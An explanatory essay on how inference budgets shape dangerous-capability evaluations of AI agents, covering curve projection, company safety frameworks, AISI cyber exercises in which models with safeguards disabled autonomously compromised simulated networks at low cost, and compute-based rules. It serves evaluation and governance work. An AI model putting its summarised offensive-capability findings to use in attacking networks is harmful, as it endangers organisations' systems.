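Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of runs with 10 million tokens and 46% with 20 million. Many curves pass through both points. If d is the number of doublings above 10 million tokens, three of them are

straight line: 40 + 6d

logistic: 100 × σ(−0.405 + 0.245d)

shrinking gains: 40 + 30 × (1 − 0.8^d)

The straight line adds 6 percentage points per doubling of the token budget. The logistic curve adds a constant amount to the log-odds of success, so it can never pass 100%. On the third curve, each doubling adds 80% as much as the one before, and the score approaches 70%.

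| Budget (tokens) | Straight line | Logistic | Shrinking gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 20 million | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| 100 million | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| 1 billion | 80% | 77% | 63% |
| 10 billion | Nearly 100% | 88% | 67% |

The projections differ by only 4 points at 100 million tokens but by 33 at 10 billion. The straight line passes 100% soon after that, so it must be wrong at some point. One more measurement, at 40 million tokens, would barely help to choose between the curves, because they predict scores between 50.8% and 52.1% there, and detecting a difference that small takes roughly 6,000 independent runs.

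Sampling error also grows as the line is extended further. If the two scores come from the same 500 independent runs, the straight line's 95% interval at 100 million tokens is 60% plus or minus 7 points. At 10 billion, it is 100% plus or minus 20 points, and the upper half of that range is impossible because a score can't exceed 100%.

AISI lists how to estimate high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question and is developing methods to do so. Evaluators can test a method on existing data by withholding the results from larger budgets. For example, they could fit a curve to results up to 5 million tokens and check how well it predicts the scores at 50 million.

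*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) applies this kind of check to individual runs. It cuts each run at 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of its budget and asks three language models and a curve-fitting program to predict the best score at later points. Each forecaster gives three quantiles, which makes it possible to judge the stated uncertainty as well as the forecast. The study compares each forecaster's error with the error from assuming that the score will not improve further.

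The study excludes runs that do not improve after the cut from that comparison, because the simple assumption is exactly right for them and the ratio of errors is undefined, and reports them separately. A safety forecast needs both parts, since it must predict whether progress will continue and how far it will go. Even the earliest cut tests a projection over only a factor of 20, which provides little evidence about projections over a factor of 100,000.

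An evaluator should therefore report the range across several plausible curves, with sampling error added. In the example, the curves still roughly agree at five times the tested budget. At 500 times, the projections are scenarios that depend mainly on the choice of formula.

### What short runs cannot show

On some tasks, success rates at small budgets can't be used to project success at larger ones, because every attempt at the small budgets fails. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed its 32-step network exercise in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens. No model completed the exercise with under 30 million tokens, so any curve fitted to success rates from a 10-million-token test would have predicted zero at 100 million.

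Counting completed steps gives an earlier signal. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. If each further tenfold increase added the same number of steps, the model would average 32 at nearly 40 billion tokens. But the steps vary in difficulty, and the average does not show how likely a model is to finish. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and a model that stopped at step 22 in every run would have the same average but never complete the exercise.

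The data are also sparsest at the largest budgets, which matter most for a projection. For three of the older models in that comparison, AISI had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million.

Long runs can fail in ways that short ones rarely do. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance, in every 10 million tokens, of making a mistake it cannot undo. This would hardly affect results on a test capped at 10 million tokens, and there is a 37% chance that 100 such runs would contain no such mistake. At 100 million tokens, about 10% of runs would have failed this way. At 1 billion, 63% would have, and at 10 billion, almost all. A projection from the short runs would leave out these failures and be far too high.

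An attacker could avoid some of these failures by saving the agent's progress and restarting from there, or by making many shorter attempts. Evaluators should therefore project performance separately for long runs and for repeated attempts. For repeated attempts, they need the success rate on each task, not just the average across tasks.

A projection can also be too low. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the small gains they saw on software tasks above the usual budgets apply to the methods they tested, mainly longer single runs. Other ways of dividing the same computation might produce larger gains. A well-funded group could also spend part of its money on a better harness, which would raise the whole curve.

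### Budgets in company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says its tests should approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model. To do this, the company uses the highest system settings, the best available harnesses, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to release the model's weights, testing may also include further training. OpenAI treats any result as a lower bound on what the model might do in the real world.

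The framework's section on measuring capabilities gives no budget in tokens, money or time. One evaluator could stop at $10 per run and another at $10,000, and both would be following the framework.

Cost affects which risks OpenAI tracks, because one criterion is that people could not have caused the same harm at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. But the capability thresholds do not mention cost. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of two, covers a model that can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal, whether doing so costs $100 or $10 million.

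When OpenAI restated this definition in 2026, it said preliminary test results for its upcoming Astra model were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. It responded by testing its safeguards and security more heavily. Similarly, if the plausible range of an uncertain projection includes the threshold, the developer can prepare safeguards before larger tests show whether the model reaches it.

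Anthropic's policy includes cost in one of its thresholds. A model reaches the level for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". If those employees cost $1 billion a year, a model that did their work for $4 billion would qualify, but one that cost $10 billion would not. A separate condition, dramatic acceleration of AI progress, has no cost limit.

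For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic specifies the attacker's resources instead. The threshold is about whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of scarce experts. The policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The team would spend only part of that money on running the model.

Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must include evaluations and results for the models it covers. The policy's sections on thresholds and Risk Reports do not specify a budget for those evaluations. The company says it cannot yet be highly specific in advance about which tests will be used to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

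AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview gives a fuller account, with the maximum budget, the number of runs for each model, and a plot of average steps against tokens.

| Document | Cost or resources in the threshold | Test budget |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | None | Not stated |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | A cost limit for automated AI research; an example of a well-funded weapons team | Not stated |
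| AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview | Sets no threshold | Up to 100 million tokens per run |

The two companies could fill this gap without setting one budget for all tests. In each threshold, they could state how much they assume an attacker would spend. In each test report, they could give the largest budget tested and the method used to project results from that budget to the attacker's.

### The Zero Energy test

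AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a test in which cost makes the risk easier to judge. Three OpenAI models tried to compromise a simulated company network without human help. Zero Energy was AISI's hardest such exercise. Its network had stronger security than the 32-step network, and AISI had not planted a way in.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
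|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median cost of a success | $168 | $429 | None to measure |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | None to measure |

The costs and times come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Every completed run succeeded, so no failed runs add to the cost per success. But that figure depends on the average cost of a run, which could be well above the median if a few runs were expensive.

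The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. No security team was watching the network. It was also smaller than most company networks, so there were fewer possible ways in but also less to search. However, the models had no internet access.

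AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The definition of Critical does not mention cost, so a success at $1 million would have counted too. The low cost still matters because it removes the need for a projection. If success had cost $1 million, the danger would have come mainly from governments and large criminal groups. At $168, almost anyone with access to an unguarded version could afford an attempt, and $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attempts. With the cost of computing hardly an obstacle, safety depends mostly on the model's safeguards, control of access and active defence of the network.

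All 12 attempts succeeded, but with so few runs, the true success rate under these conditions could still be as low as about 78%. That would raise the cost per success only modestly, so it hardly affects the conclusion.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because, according to Thesis9, AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even 12 failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate as high as 22%. The test shows that GPT-5.6 Sol was much weaker under these conditions, but not what it could do with a larger budget.

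The time limit matters too. GPT-6 Astra's median success took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". It had spent five months building the exercise and expected it to stay difficult for longer. It has also raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year. This experience is a reason to plan long-term for better models and harnesses as well as larger budgets for existing models.

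### Rules based on training computation

Some proposed rules would regulate models by the computation used to train them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, proposes prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requiring approval and oversight for runs above 10²². A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training after the main run. Such rules are attractive because regulators can apply them before a model exists, but they may miss abilities that come from using more computation at test time.

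Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites o1, whose scores on a mathematics competition rose with both more training and more computation per question. If developers can make up for less training with more computation per question, a model below a training limit might match one above it.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a MIRI fellowship project, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute would need about 25 times (10^1.4) as much compute at test time to do the same task. This fits an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of 10 to 100 times.

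The example behind the figure gives a lower number. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The models with less training needed 14.4 times as many tokens, a difference of about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

A ratio of tokens also differs from a ratio of computation, because smaller models use less computation per token. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a standard guide to balancing a model's size against its training data, a model trained with a tenth of the computation has about a third as many parameters. Each token then takes about a third as much arithmetic, so 14.4 times the tokens would require only about 4.6 times the computation. Real models do not follow this balance closely, but the calculation shows that the estimate of 1.4 may overstate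 the computation needed to make up for less training.

Even at the higher rate, a training limit restricts some uses much more than others. Suppose a task costs $10 with a model above the limit and $250 with one below it. A company running a million of these tasks would pay an extra $240 million, which could make the product unprofitable. Someone with a single valuable or dangerous task would pay only $240 more.

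Larger substitutions of test-time computation for training computation would be more worrying. At the estimated rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would need about 16,000 (10^4.2) times as much test-time computation to match one trained with 10²⁷. A $10 task would then cost about $160,000, which a well-funded group could afford.

Ruiloba Portilla doubts that using more tokens at test time can substitute for training compute to that extent. In every half-year period examined, scores levelled off at some number of tokens, and models trained with more compute scored higher at any token budget. On that evidence, a limit on training compute still restricts what people can achieve at test time.

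The evidence is weaker for agents. The analysis averages the ten best models at each level of token use, so the points on a curve can come from different models. Many of the benchmarks consist of single questions, whereas AISI's cyber agents were still improving at 50 million tokens. The token count at which scores peaked also generally rose over time, so a limit based on older models could be too low for newer ones.

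A comparison of two related models gives better evidence that the exchange rate depends on the task. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b together, and trained the larger one with nine times as much computation. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much per extra token. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, the smaller one gained more. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that test-time computation replaces training most effectively on harder tasks, but the SciCode result suggests the opposite, since the smaller model gained less from each extra token.

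Test-time computation can also affect training. A developer could let a model work for a long time on many problems, then use its best solutions to train another model of similar size. The second model might perform better without long reasoning, and the developer could repeat the process. A rule that counts only the training run would miss the computation used to produce the solutions. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this practice are in place, because developers are building smaller models and the cost of running them is falling, but has no direct evidence that it is happening. Counting the computation used to generate training data could close part of this gap in the rule.

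Training computation therefore works better as a reason to test a model than as a measure of its danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, depends on legal thresholds for computation, but its *Preparedness Framework* does not.

### Expense, falling prices and unlimited budgets

Testing at an attacker's budget can be very expensive. At $10,000 per run, five runs on each of 100 tasks would cost $5 million. Evaluators can reduce the cost by testing fewer tasks at higher budgets. Doing 500 runs at $20 each, 20 runs at $1,000 each and two runs at $10,000 each would cost $50,000 in total. AISI similarly reserves very large budgets for the hardest tasks.

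If one of the two highest-budget runs succeeds, the evaluator knows that the model can do the task at that budget. If both fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 78%. A reduced design is therefore better at finding a dangerous capability than at ruling one out. Developers who want to show that a model is safe need more runs at high budgets, or safeguards that do not depend on the result.

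Another objection to setting a threshold in dollars is that the same budget buys more capability as prices fall. A capability that costs $1 million today would cost $100,000 in a year if prices fell tenfold. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of benchmarks falls much faster, by a median factor of 73 a year. At that rate, the $1 million capability would cost about $14,000 after a year. But the estimate is unstable. Weighting the trends by their precision gives a factor of 32,000 a year, and removing one outlying group reduces that to 27.

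A model can cross a safety threshold without changing, because the risk changes when more people can afford to use it for harm. The evaluator can record the result in tokens, which stays fixed, and recalculate the price at regular intervals. Anthropic's Risk Reports would suit this because they cover all publicly deployed models every three to six months. OpenAI's framework calls for testing when a deployment is new or changes significantly, and its examples do not include a fall in price.

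A developer can also plan for falling token prices. If prices fall tenfold a year and a model will be in use for two years, the same sum will buy 100 times as many tokens by the end. The safety test should then cover 100 times the token budget that an attacker could afford at release. This precaution matters most for openly released models, which the developer cannot withdraw when prices fall.

The hardest objection is that a large enough budget makes any model look dangerous. An agent with a 0.01% chance of success per attempt will almost certainly succeed eventually if its attempts are independent and it can recognise a success. At $10 per attempt, each success would cost $100,000 on average. For an agent with a one-in-a-billion chance, the average would be $10 billion. A rule that ignored cost would treat both agents the same as one that succeeds every time, so it would not help a developer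 decide which needs stronger safeguards.

A threshold should therefore be set at a budget that a particular kind of attacker could plausibly have. It can also depend on how the model's cost compares with that of the alternatives. If a group could hire people to do the same work for $20,000, a model that costs $100,000 adds little. But attackers can't always hire the experts they need. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns knowledge held by perhaps a few hundred specialists, most of whom would presumably refuse to help at any price. A model that could replace them would be dangerous even if it cost far more than their salaries.

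### A specimen report

The completed report below uses the invented model from the projection example. The safety threshold is reached if an attacker who can spend $100 per task would succeed at least half of the time.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model M, version of 1 November 2026; refusals turned off; up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call |
| Tasks | 100 pass-or-fail tasks, five runs each |
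| Harness | Basic command-line harness, version 1.2; compaction at 130,000 tokens |
| Unit | All input, output and reasoning tokens at full weight; average price $1 per million on the test date |
| Cap | 20 million tokens per run; agent sees its remaining budget; no turn or time limit |
| Feedback | Agent learns whether each answer is correct and may submit again |
| Human help | None after the opening instruction |
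| Safety threshold | 50% average success at $100 per task, or 100 million tokens |
| Curve | 28% at 2.5 million tokens, 34% at 5 million, 40% at 10 million, 46% at 20 million |
| Consistency at the cap | 25 tasks solved in all five runs; 70 solved at least once |
| Cost at the cap | $12.60 per run on average; $27 per success |
| Plateau status | No plateau; the last doubling added 6 points, from 30 late successes in 500 runs |
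| Projection to 100 million tokens | 56% to 60%, depending on the curve; sampling error of about 7 points either way |
| Decision | Threshold not ruled out; apply safeguards now and test 20 tasks at 100 million tokens |

The model scored below 50% at every budget tested, so reporting only its 46% score would have placed it under the threshold.
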